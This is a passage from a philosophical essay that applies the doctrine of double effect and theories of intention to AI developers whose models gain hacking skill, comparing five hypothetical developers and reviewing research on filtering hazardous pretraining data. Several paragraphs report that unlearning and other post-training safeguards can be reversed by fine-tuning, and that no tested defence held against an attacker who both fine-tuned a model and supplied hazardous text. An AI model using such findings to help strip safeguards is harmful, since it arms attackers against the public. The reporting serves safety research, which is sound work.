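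This explains better than an appeal to intention alone why the terror bomber seems worse, but it counts some innocent people as wrongdoers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation also deliberately involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation contributed to the death. Something else, presumably the patient's consent and the hope of saving his life, must explain why she may operate.

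### The duty to spare people

The doctrine of double effect permits a harmful side effect only if the good is in proportion to the harm. People who invoke the doctrine often overlook this condition once they have established that the harm was a side effect. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he only wants to relieve the pain.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer added a further requirement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that soldiers must not only avoid intending to harm civilians but also intend *not* to harm them, which philosophers call "double intention". Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) explains why the older requirement was too easy to meet. A soldier who knew that his attack would kill civilians could satisfy it by concentrating on the military target and carrying out the attack as planned.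 Walzer wanted the soldier to show his intention by taking precautions, including some that put himself at risk.

Walzer's example was Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He worried that civilians might be inside, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer thought we should expect this of a soldier and did not regard it as heroism.

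According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the dominant view among just war theorists is that soldiers must accept the greater risk up to a certain point, but theorists don't agree on where that point lies. NATO pilots in the Kosovo war flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire and suffered no combat deaths, but their bombing was reportedly less accurate and killed more civilians as a result. Luban notes that even describing such a choice is difficult, because the description depends on what we expect of pilots. Those who fly high are shifting their own risk onto civilians if we expect pilots to fly low, but if we expect pilots to protect themselves, those who fly low are being exceptionally brave. The same difficulty arises with AI safeguards, since a missing filter looks like a danger imposed on the public only if developers ought to have one.

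The rules of war require armies to take all feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians of an attack. Philosophers rarely mention a warning when they describe the tactical bomber, but we can't tell whether he acted permissibly without knowing whether he gave one or could have.

### The doctrine applied to the five developers

For the five developers, the act is releasing or selling the model, the good effect is what customers gain from it, and the bad effect is the injury to the hospital's patients. The table lists the four traditional conditions and Walzer's additional one.

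| Case | Act acceptable in itself? | Harm unintended? | Harm not a means? | Good in proportion? | Enough done to spare people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither expected nor tested for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if a careful developer would not have tested |
| 2. Forecast, confirmed, sensible precautions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | Probably |
| 3. Forecast, confirmed, cheap precautions left out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
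| 4. Trained for defenders, obtained by an attacker | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it controlled access well |
| 5. Trained for attackers and sold to them | No | Perhaps | Doubtful | No | No |

The doctrine helps the developer in case 2 most. This developer wants people to use its model for programming and research, and would be better off if no attacker ever used it. Since it has taken the sensible precautions, it may release the model if the benefits are large enough. This condition is vague, and some critics say that the specific principles we use to fill it in are what really justify the act. Peter Cataldo, writing on Catholic health care ethics, lists what to consider: how bad the harm is, how certain it is, how closely it follows from the act, how far it depends on the act, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. The harm depends less on this release if the attacker could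 have done as well with another company's model, but the benefits must be much greater if the model gives attackers an ability that nobody else offers.

Even then, the permission may require more than the developer in case 2 did. That developer took the precautions available at modest cost, but Richards risked his life. A company risks only money and time, so it is hard to see why Walzer would let it stop at modest cost. Anthropic went further when it held back a general release of Mythos Preview. The developer could reply that a soldier's caution endangers mainly the soldier, whereas a delayed release also deprives customers, some of whom would have used the model to protect their own systems. That is a fair objection to long delays, but a weak one to brief delays or a period of restricted access.

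Case 3 fails even though nobody intended any harm. The model with 300 million users could be expected to lead to six serious injuries a year. Suppose a cheap safeguard would have prevented three of them. The benefits to users may well outweigh six injuries as comfortably as three, so the overall balance hardly distinguishes this developer from a careful one. The developer is at fault because it allowed three injuries that it could have prevented cheaply. The version of the doctrine in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* already covers this, because it requires anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one to do so. Aquinas reached a similar result in the article after the one on self-defence. He wrote that someone whose lawful occupation leads to a death is not guilty if he took due care, but is guilty of homicide if he did not.

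Carelessness is enough to make the release in case 3 wrong, so there is no need to claim that the developer intended the harm. People may be tempted to claim this because they disapprove of the result. Research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe has shown that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

The developer in case 1 did not foresee the harm, so the distinction between intending and foreseeing does not help us judge the developer. Aquinas's remarks on due care do help. He thought that a death by pure chance was no sin, but that someone who should have removed the cause of a death and did not was "in a sense" guilty of it. Whether that describes this developer depends on what a careful company of its size would have tested for.

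In case 4 the developer deliberately created the dangerous skill, but the doctrine is concerned with whether it intended the *harm*. Its plan to help defenders works even if no attacker ever gets the model, so the patients' injuries play no part in the plan. One could object that a skill at breaking into computers is wrong to create, or too closely tied to the harm to count as separate from it (the closeness problem, discussed in the next section). If that objection fails, the release may well be permissible. The benefits are also of the right kind, since hospitals that use the model will be harder to attack. Much then depends on how the developer chose its customers. If it checked them properly, it may have a better defence than the developer in case 3, which never aimed at a dangerous skill.

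The developer in case 5 resembles the merchants with the oil. Even if it does not intend the injuries, it knowingly equips criminals for an attack, which is not a neutral act, and profit does not justify the harm. Its position is worse still on Quinn's version if its customers are extortionists. A gang that freezes a hospital's computers relies on the danger to patients to make the hospital pay, and the developer's sales depend on gangs getting paid.

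None of this settles who must pay for the harm. A developer that acted permissibly in case 2 might still owe compensation, just as the relatives in Foot's example could sue the hospital. Under the doctrine, people are still answerable for the side effects they foresee and must be able to justify them.

### When the harm needs a second person

The bombers kill the civilians themselves, but in the five cases nobody gets hurt until an attacker acts. This difference has been a focus for writers who apply the doctrine to *dual-use* research, which people can use for good or harm, such as work on dangerous viruses.

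Adam Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, thought the doctrine useful mainly for clarifying concepts. A scientist trying to create a lethal germ for a bad purpose should obviously be stopped. The questions are harder when everyone means well, because the answers then depend on how large the dangers are and whether they can be reduced without losing the benefits. Briggle concluded that risk assessment and scenario studies are better practical guides. They are certainly better for cases 2 and 3, where the developers' intentions are identical.

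Martin Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, is more hopeful about the doctrine and suggests that dual use may be a special case of it. He values it because it gives moral weight to the kind of action someone performs as well as to its results. But he also finds that it fits dual use badly in several ways. The intentions often belong to groups, as they do in a company, the results are uncertain, so one has to reason about probabilities, and the question is usually whether to avoid enabling someone else's wrong. He also asks whether the doctrine applies when the danger lies in the technology itself and nobody knows whether or when it will emerge. An incidental capability is in this position before anyone has tested for it. Where nobody can even name the danger, he writes, the only possible obligation is to stay out of the research, though he admits that uncertain outcomes are part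 of research. The worry about unknown dangers fades once capability tests have shown what a model can do.

Uniacke argues that dual-use dilemmas are not standard cases of double effect, because in standard cases the bad effect is usually direct and close to certain. A researcher who publishes a finding often cannot say how likely anyone is to misuse it. Uniacke still sees no reason in principle why a foreseen side effect could not include another person's wrongdoing.

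Uniacke gives two examples. In the first, the Gestapo will torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who refuses can foresee the torture but has not given the torturers any means of carrying it out. In the second, someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful he is, he will almost certainly one day serve a customer who drives home drunk and perhaps kills somebody. Uniacke thinks the bartender is closer to the dual-use researcher, because he supplies something that the wrongdoer uses. The bartender also resembles the developer in case 2, who is careful with each customer but has so many that some harm is nearly certain.

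From this she derives the test that people are responsible for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and their own act gave that person the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that they must take the harm into account beforehand and answer for it afterwards, and that they deserve some blame if they have no justification or excuse. Cases 2, 3 and 5 meet this test. Case 4 meets it if misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and case 1 meets it if the developer should have foreseen the skill and its misuse.

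The test does not use the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it. Uniacke asks whether we need the doctrine to reach these conclusions, and perhaps we don't. The doctrine's main contribution to dual-use cases may be to rule out the idea that either good intentions or a favourable balance of benefits is enough on its own.

Uniacke also concludes that the person who supplied the means has a stronger duty than other people to prevent the harm, because she has contributed to it. The developer's duties therefore continue after release. If the developer in case 2 notices that someone is using an account to probe hospital networks, it has a reason to close the account, one that a rival company watching from outside does not have. In case 4, if the attacker has stolen a copy of the model, the developer cannot switch that copy off, but it can still tell hospitals which flaws the model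 is good at finding and help repair them.

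## Whether the dangerous capability can be separated from the useful one

The doctrine of double effect excuses some harms because they are side effects, but people can often make a harm look like a side effect by describing their aim very narrowly. A developer could say that it wanted a model that repairs software, and that the ability to attack software merely came with it. To judge this claim, we need to settle a philosophical question about when two things are so closely connected that nobody can aim at one without aiming at the other. We also need experiments to find out whether the developer could have built the useful model without the dangerous ability.

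### The bomber who needs his victims to look dead

A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that, strictly speaking, the bomber doesn't need anyone to die. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. He could therefore claim that he intended their apparent deaths and merely foresaw the real ones.

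Foot had raised the same difficulty with a story about cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. If they blow him up with their stick of dynamite, they could say that they only wanted him in small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot found this ridiculous because his death seems so close to their aim that it must count as part of it, but she admitted that it is hard to say how close is close enough. *Plans and their Accomplishment* has a similar case, in which a man agrees to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees. The mammal turns out to be the zookeeper, and the man pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal.

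Philosophers call this the closeness problem. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) describes the worry that intentions can be so precise that hardly anyone needs to intend harm, in which case the doctrine of double effect fails to condemn acts that are plainly wrong.

Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether someone deliberately involves the victims because that serves his plan, so it doesn't matter whether the terror bomber wants them dead or only dead-looking. Fischer and his co-authors object with a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and lies to Sam to get him out of the way. Sam drives to a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills him on the road. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition seems to put Jack in the same class as the bomber. Quinn could answer that the harm has to come from the very thing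 that was useful, and Jack needed Sam out of the library, not on the road. But then the bomber can say that he needed the civilians to look dead, and that something else killed them. So Quinn still has to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful part of the plan.

Jack is easy to excuse if we add that the person must foresee the harm, which is probably what Quinn meant. *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (FitzPatrick 2006) gives a harder case. A bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government will see the ruins from afar and believe that thousands have died. At the last minute he learns that the inhabitants have come back, and he bombs the city anyway. Their presence doesn't help his plan, so on Quinn's view he is like the tactical bomber, though most people would class him with the terror bomber.

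The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a version of Quinn's view. Roughly, they hold that intending to involve people without their consent, in a way one foresees will harm them, is as wrong as intending the harm. It is hard to explain why involvement matters so much. If people may refuse to be sacrificed as a means to someone else's good cause, they can surely also refuse to be killed as a by-product of it.

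FitzPatrick instead tries to define closeness. In his view, someone who aims at one thing also aims at whatever they know it *constitutes*, but may only foresee what it *causes*. Being blown to bits is the fat man's death, not an earlier event that causes it. When a driver turns a runaway tram onto a side track, by contrast, the turn causes the death of a man further down the track as a separate event. The driver may be certain that the man will die and still not intend it.

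This seems to sort the standard cases well, though FitzPatrick accepts that it leaves grey areas. If a woman cuts an attacker to get away and he dies the next day, she did not intend his death. But if he dies after ten seconds, it is less clear that the cut and the death are separate events. One objection is that being blown up is only a very quick and reliable cause of death, so "constitutes" just means "causes with hardly any delay". Another is that people don't intend every description of what they do. Someone who rescues five people may know that five is a prime number without aiming to rescue a prime number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear resolution has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the hardest form of the problem is still unsolved.

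### One skill or two

Under FitzPatrick's test, the developer in case 4, which trains its model in hacking to help defenders, fairly clearly intends the skill but not the harm, even if it is quite sure that some harm will follow. The model's skill does not constitute anyone's injury. An injury happens later, as a separate event, and only if an attacker gets hold of the model and decides to use it.

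Searching for a software flaw to patch it takes the same work as searching for one to exploit it. The searches differ only in what the searcher plans to do with the flaw. So a developer that trains a model to find flaws for defenders can't say it merely foresaw that the model could find them for attackers, because both uses rely on the same ability, which the developer intended the model to have.

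A model can be good at fixing flaws and still be largely unable to exploit them, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when it could hardly write a working exploit for Firefox. This suggests that programming and exploitation are distinct skills and that the first causes the second. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so on FitzPatrick's account it could claim that it aimed at better programming and at most foresaw the skill at exploitation. But the two models were only about two months apart, and a gap between the skills that closes so quickly probably belongs in one of FitzPatrick's grey areas.

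His test also requires that the person know of the connection. The developer in case 1 aims at good programming without realising that hacking skill comes with it, so it does not intend the hacking skill, however close the two are. The developers in cases 2 and 3 forecast the skill, so they can't use this excuse.

FitzPatrick's remarks on *area bombing* bear on how developers collect training data. A pilot who flattens a whole district to kill one militant can't say he was trying to hit only the militant, because he chose a weapon too blunt to spare the neighbours. A developer that trains on nearly everything it can collect has also chosen a blunt method, which takes in the literature on pathogens along with recipes and case law. The analogy is imperfect, because knowledge doesn't injure anyone by itself. But we would think worse of the pilot if he had a more accurate weapon and didn't use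 it, and researchers have begun to investigate whether developers have a more precise method.

### Keeping hazardous text out of the training data

A developer can train a model on unfiltered data and then train it to refuse dangerous requests or suppress what it knows. These measures are easy to undo if the developer publishes the model's weights. "Unlearning" techniques, for example, try to make a trained model forget a subject. The *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that others can reverse them by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

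The alternative is to remove the hazardous text before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got the unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers listed terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens and marked every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all the marked documents, about 8.4% of the main data set. A gentler one used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last part of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

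The researchers gave the models a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and gene editing, which stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in subjects outside biology, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

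The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models largely resisted this, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, with no intent to break safeguards, soon broke the ones added after training but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A well-funded attacker could train for longer, but filtering is a big improvement on a safeguard that fails after 100 examples.

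Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gave it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract along with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding *circuit breaking*, a technique that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, could block this, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the paper could usually read it without the model's help. They also suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could train it without the hazardous knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

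Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and again trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. The models kept the useful abilities that the researchers measured. The result is encouraging for preserving those abilities but less so for safety, because the model had little harmful knowledge to begin with and kept most of it.

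Removing individual tokens from the training data seems to work much better than removing whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a newer paper by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, compared the two methods using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and token filtering did better. The largest effect was in a model with 1.8 billion weights, which was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. The filtered model kept its ability in neighbouring fields.

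These models are tiny compared with the leading ones, which may be able to reconstruct more from what a filter misses. Bengio and colleagues also warn that it is hard to ensure that such a huge data set contains no hazardous text. Even so, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data for its open-weights model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the big companies "could absolutely do this", but say very little about whether they do.

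### Why hacking is harder to remove

All three experiments dealt with weapons, biology or medicine. Hacking skill will probably be harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because customers value strong coding ability, which is also useful for attacking computers.

Much of the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is in specialist documents that a developer could leave out of the training data without most chatbot users noticing. Hacking, however, depends on understanding what code does, and a model learns that from code, which a developer can't leave out if it wants to sell a programming assistant. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was an error in how the system checked a range of numbers. A model that can write that check correctly has much of the skill needed to notice when someone else got it wrong.

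Filtering is also weakest where the user supplies the information, as often happens in hacking. Mythos Preview had access to the source code in which it found flaws. It relied on its skill at reasoning about code, and there is no obvious set of documents a developer could delete to remove that skill.

A developer could still leave exploit write-ups out of the training data and avoid training tasks that involve breaking into practice computers. This might make the model worse at building attacks, and less useful to defenders, who often need a working exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview also suggests that much of the skill would return as the model got better at programming. So developers mostly separate helpful from harmful hacking by deciding who may use the model and what it will refuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

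### Does every layer of training express an intention?

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, October 2026) that people's intentions shape a machine-learning system at every stage, and that responsibility should follow those intentions. He thinks a developer is too quick to say that nobody intended a capability just because nobody aimed the training at it.

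Hilbert divides the development and use of an AI system into five layers. First, someone chooses the objective, meaning the score that training will push up or down. Second, the developer picks the data and adjusts the model's behaviour. Third, a company, often a different one, decides where to offer the model and with what safeguards. Fourth, a user types a request. Fifth, the people who run or use the system must watch for harm and respond to it. An identifiable person decides something at every layer, so Hilbert thinks the chain of human intention never breaks, though it can become weak. It would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not come from any human, and he says no existing system can.

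Hilbert compares a model to a die. A manufacturer who puts the same number on every face intends the result of each roll, while one who makes a fair die intends only the spread of possible results and is at most reckless or negligent about any particular one. A language model is a die with astronomically many sides. Its maker chose the process that makes some answers likely and others rare, but did not choose what it would tell a given user. Hilbert would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and by what it knew or should have known, using the Model Penal Code's scale from purpose to negligence. For a capability that emerged by accident, he would ask whether that category of harm was a foreseeable risk of the enterprise, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.

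The argument is good at showing how many decisions a developer makes. "It emerged from training" sounds like a report about the weather, and Hilbert is right that somebody chose the data and the objective, and then chose to release the result. It also helps to spread responsibility among several companies. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and declares this in the paper.)

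But intending an objective doesn't mean intending everything that results from pursuing it. Hilbert says that intentional means are part of the intended end, and cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one has chosen. That is true, but it doesn't extend to by-products. A farmer who sprays his crops intends to kill the insects, and the spray that ends up in the river doesn't help him do it. He may be badly at fault for polluting the river, but to show that, we have to consider what he could foresee and what else he could have done.

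For most purposes, hazardous biology knowledge isn't a means to anything the developer wants, so the developer is no worse off than the farmer. Learning virology does help a model predict virology papers, and prediction is the training objective, but it is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, which is a model that people find useful. The filtering experiments show that, at least in small models, removing hazardous biology does little or no damage to the other abilities the researchers tested. The skill of finding software flaws looks much more like a means, since a model that can't see what is wrong with a program can't repair it.

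Hilbert partly concedes the point when he writes that liability doesn't require anyone to have intended a specific output. The case then depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a better design was available. These are the ordinary questions of negligence, and a court could ask them without any theory of layered intention. People also make choices at every stage of producing a bridge or a bread knife, so the presence of such choices doesn't show which makers are at fault.

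Grading by specificity also has a problem, because the grade depends on what the intention was about. If intentions about the model's output count, the developer in case 4 is graded worse than the careless one in case 3. If only intentions about harm to patients count, neither developer had a specific one, so any difference between their grades has to come from foreseeability.

### What kind of choice it is to leave a hazard in

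If a dangerous capability could be removed easily without making the model less useful, the developer can sincerely say that it never wanted the capability, but it has little excuse for leaving it in. If the danger is bound up with a useful skill, as hacking is with programming, the developer can hardly claim that it didn't intend the skill. It has a much better excuse, though, because it could avoid the danger only by giving up something valuable. A liability rule based only on intent would therefore be most lenient when the danger was easiest to remove.

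Unlike a bystander, a developer assembles the data and runs the training itself, so including papers on making viruses more infectious is as much its choice as leaving them out. Even a developer that says it "just used everything" made a decision, since filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power.

A developer that leaves out the filter accepts a risk it could have reduced, in order to save some money and trouble. It isn't deciding to harm anybody, and usually it isn't deciding to create a dangerous capability either. If it knew about the hazard and the filter and went ahead without one, it may have been reckless. If it never thought about the matter, it was at most negligent. Calling the omission a choice doesn't turn it into purpose in either case. The filter's low cost does make the risk hard to justify.

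A developer may have a justification for leaving dangerous material in its training data. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge that a weapons maker does, and a filter that removes 8% of the documents will remove a lot of harmless science. But the developer would have to explain why those researchers could not use a restricted model, or the kind of separate database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A company that keeps its model on its own computers also has a stronger defense than one that publishes the weights, because it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies that other people run, so what it left in the data matters much more.

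In the five cases, the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, and no known data filter would have prevented that at modest cost. The precautions the developer in case 3 neglected would therefore have to be measures such as checking customers or blocking obvious attack work. If the model had instead helped someone make a pathogen, filtering the data would be a strong candidate for the modest-cost precaution that separates case 2 from case 3.

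Filtering the training data is cheap only before training starts. A developer that discovers the hazard in its capability tests has already paid for training, and would have to train the model again from the beginning if it filtered the data then. So it has to decide whether to filter based on a forecast, before training, when it can truthfully say that it doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

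## Whether intention bears on permission, on blame or on neither

Before training, a developer rarely knows exactly what its model will be able to do, so "we never meant it to do that" will often be true. People who think this should reduce what the developer owes are relying on something like the following argument:

1. Causing a harm on purpose is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.
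2. A developer that did not aim at a dangerous capability at most foresaw it.
3. The law should hold people liable in proportion to how badly they acted.
4. So the law should hold a developer less liable for harm from an incidental capability than for the same harm from a targeted one.

The argument moves from intending a *harm* to intending a *capability*, and the developer in case 4 intended only the capability. If intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, that counts against at most the developer in case 5. To work, the argument would need a reason to think that creating a dangerous capability on purpose is itself wrong. That is plausible for an ability with no good use, but much less so for hacking, since hospitals need people who can find the holes in their software before criminals do.

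The second premise is also weaker at release than during training, because by release a developer that ran tests knows what its model can do. A court would usually examine the release.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether intended harm really is worse, and about what follows if it is.

### The pilot who asks permission

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) describes a tactical bomber and a terror bomber who carry out identical raids. Both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, and the blast destroys both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber wants to destroy the hospital and bombs the facility only because that will cause a big enough explosion.

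Suppose one of the pilots asks us beforehand whether he may drop the bombs, and we don't know which one he is. If intention settles what is permissible, we have to tell him that it depends on what he would be trying to do. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom McMahan quotes, found this absurd. She doubted that anyone could think the pilot should decide "by looking inward for the intention" he would have. She thought the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the world, and that these facts are the same for both pilots.

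Thomson's other example, which Cavanaugh (2016) discusses in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, is a dying patient in great pain. One drug would relieve the pain but also kill him. He desperately wants it, but the only doctor available hates him and would inject it for revenge. If her intention made the injection impermissible, he would have to go on suffering. Thomson concluded that the doctor may inject the drug, and that her reason for doing so shows something bad about her. Thomson thought people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows that they are a bad person.

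T. M. Scanlon explained how the confusion arises in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. We use moral principles beforehand to decide what to do, and afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. Afterwards, you can fairly criticise me for treating the money as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't break it, you would have said "because you promised", without mentioning my greed. Scanlon thinks terror bombing works the same way. The rules of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, and frightening civilians is not one. A terror raid is wrong because it lacks that justification, whatever the pilot intends. If a raid on a munitions factory would also demoralise the public, it is permissible only if it would have been permissible without that effect.

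Intention still matters in Scanlon's account, but mainly for blame. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of Scanlon's later book on the subject, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but his reasons give the act a different meaning, and blame depends on that meaning.

A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model is in much the same position as the Prime Minister in one of Scanlon's examples, who must decide whether to approve a bombing raid. The Prime Minister would ask about the target and the likely deaths, but would hardly ask what the commander intended. The regulator likewise needs to know what the model can do, who will get it, how good the safeguards are and what people will gain from it. On this view, the developer in case 3 is not permitted to release its model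 because it left out a cheap precaution, even though it never aimed to give the model hacking skill. Intention can still be useful evidence. A regulator who learns that a company plans to sell to attackers can infer that it will not check its customers, which bears on who will have the model. Thomson could accept that, because who will have the model is a fact about the world.

### Replies in defence of intention

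FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding of the doctrine of double effect. He distinguishes a type of act from a particular performance of it, and restates the doctrine so that a particular agent's character does not lead to absurd results like the one about the doctor.

McMahan does not think that pilots should inspect their own intentions, since someone who wants to act rightly usually has no settled intention until she has worked out what she may do. The terror bomber already has one, and he may want to know whether he can drop the bombs in order to terrorise the enemy. Thomson agrees that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing children. McMahan concludes that the pilot may not act on that intention.

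Thomson and McMahan also disagree about a man called Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that Alfred may give it to her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her, but not in order to kill her. He adds that "permissible" has several meanings, since an act can be permissible relative to what the person believes, to the evidence available to him, or to the facts.

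Judging the developer in case 1 by the facts, by its beliefs or by the evidence can give different answers. It believed it was releasing a harmless programming assistant, but it released a capable hacking tool. Anyone deciding whether to blame it would probably care most about the evidence, which now includes three years of other companies' published warnings about hacking.

McMahan also limits what his view implies for people in authority. Suppose a commander must choose a pilot to destroy a facility important enough to justify the deaths in the hospital beside it. One pilot has the right motive but would probably miss or fail to get past the air defences. The other would almost certainly succeed, but only wants to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the competent pilot, even though that pilot would act wrongly. He thinks we have far more reason to prevent harm than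 to prevent bad intentions. He would save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff rather than 100 people from a murderer about to push them off, provided that the murderer could not strike again.

This suggests that a regulator with few inspectors should mostly send them where it expects the most injuries. A careless company with 300 million users may cause more injuries than a small one that sells to criminals. But the small company will probably keep selling to them, so its intentions matter because they help predict further harm.

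Cavanaugh denies that a bad person's act can be fine. He thinks that just as a bad dancer dances badly, a doctor who seeks revenge on a patient acts badly as a doctor, so her injection is wrong. Leaving the patient in pain would also be wrong. Cavanaugh accepts this because the doctor created the dilemma herself, through earlier failings that led her to hate a patient. This seems hard on the patient, who would surely want the injection whether or not giving it is wrong.

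Cavanaugh's point about timing is still useful. By the same reasoning, a company that skipped data filtering when it was cheap can't use the cost of retraining as an excuse, whatever it intended.

Other defenders explain why intention should matter. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, draws on John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, who developed a modern version of Catholic natural law theory. On their view, people shape their characters by what they choose, so someone who chooses to kill becomes a killer in a way that someone who accepts a death as a side effect does not. People also have complete control over what they intend, whereas the effects of their actions depend partly on other causes and other people's choices. And nobody could obey an absolute ban on harmful side effects, because every choice neglects something.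 Moschella's example is turning down dinner with friends, who may feel snubbed, to work on a paper.

These reasons support applying the strictest prohibitions only to intended harm, but Moschella does not excuse all unintended harm. She thinks it would be wrong to bomb a tiny, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city, even if the pilot intended no civilian deaths. She suggests using the Golden Rule to judge whether a side effect is unfair, by asking whether we would still bomb the factory if our own citizens lived around it. The executives in case 3 could ask whether they would have left out the cheap safeguard if their own parents had been in the hospital.

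According to Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, which argues against him, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros holds that we may not, with limited exceptions, use others as a means, and that we do so when we form plans in which they serve as tools. Like Quinn's version of the doctrine, this principle would count against the developer in case 5 if its customers are extortionists, but not against the developers in the other four cases.

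The dispute is still open. McMahan thought in 2009 that the doctrine of double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. Foot, though, had changed her mind again by 1985, when she wrote that she had been wrong to call the distinction irrelevant. The outcome matters less for incidental capabilities, because none of the developers in cases 1 to 4 intends the harm. Both sides therefore have to judge them by the risks they took and the precautions they left out.

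### Payment and punishment

Even if intended harm is worse, not every kind of liability has to reflect this. A developer can be liable to compensation or to punishment, and the reasons for the two are different. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, quote a rule from Hammurabi's Code, a collection of ancient Babylonian laws. If a man wounds another in a quarrel, he must swear that he did not do so "wittingly", and pay the physicians. The oath presumably spared him a worse penalty, but it did not remove his duty to pay for the injury.

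There are good reasons for punishment to depend on the offender's state of mind. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020) mentions incentives, what the offender deserves and society's outrage. The threat of prison may deter an executive from taking a risk she knows about, but it does little about a risk she hasn't noticed, except perhaps make her look for it. So it is reasonable to punish the developer in case 1 less than the one in case 5. But these reasons concern the harm, and they don't obviously support punishing the developer in case 4 more than the one in case 3.

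An injured patient, by contrast, needs the same care whatever the developer was thinking, and if it costs $400,000 in case 2, it costs the same in case 5. The developer in case 2 could object that it is unfair to take the money from a company that did nothing wrong. That is a good reason to require *some* fault before anyone has to pay, as much of tort law does, but not to charge less for a smaller fault. A driver who glances at her phone and a driver who is racing a friend normally owe the same for the same broken leg, apart from any punitive damages. So someone could believe that the developer in case 5 deserves a far heavier punishment than the one in case 3 and that both should pay their victims in full.

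### Harm the developer could have foreseen

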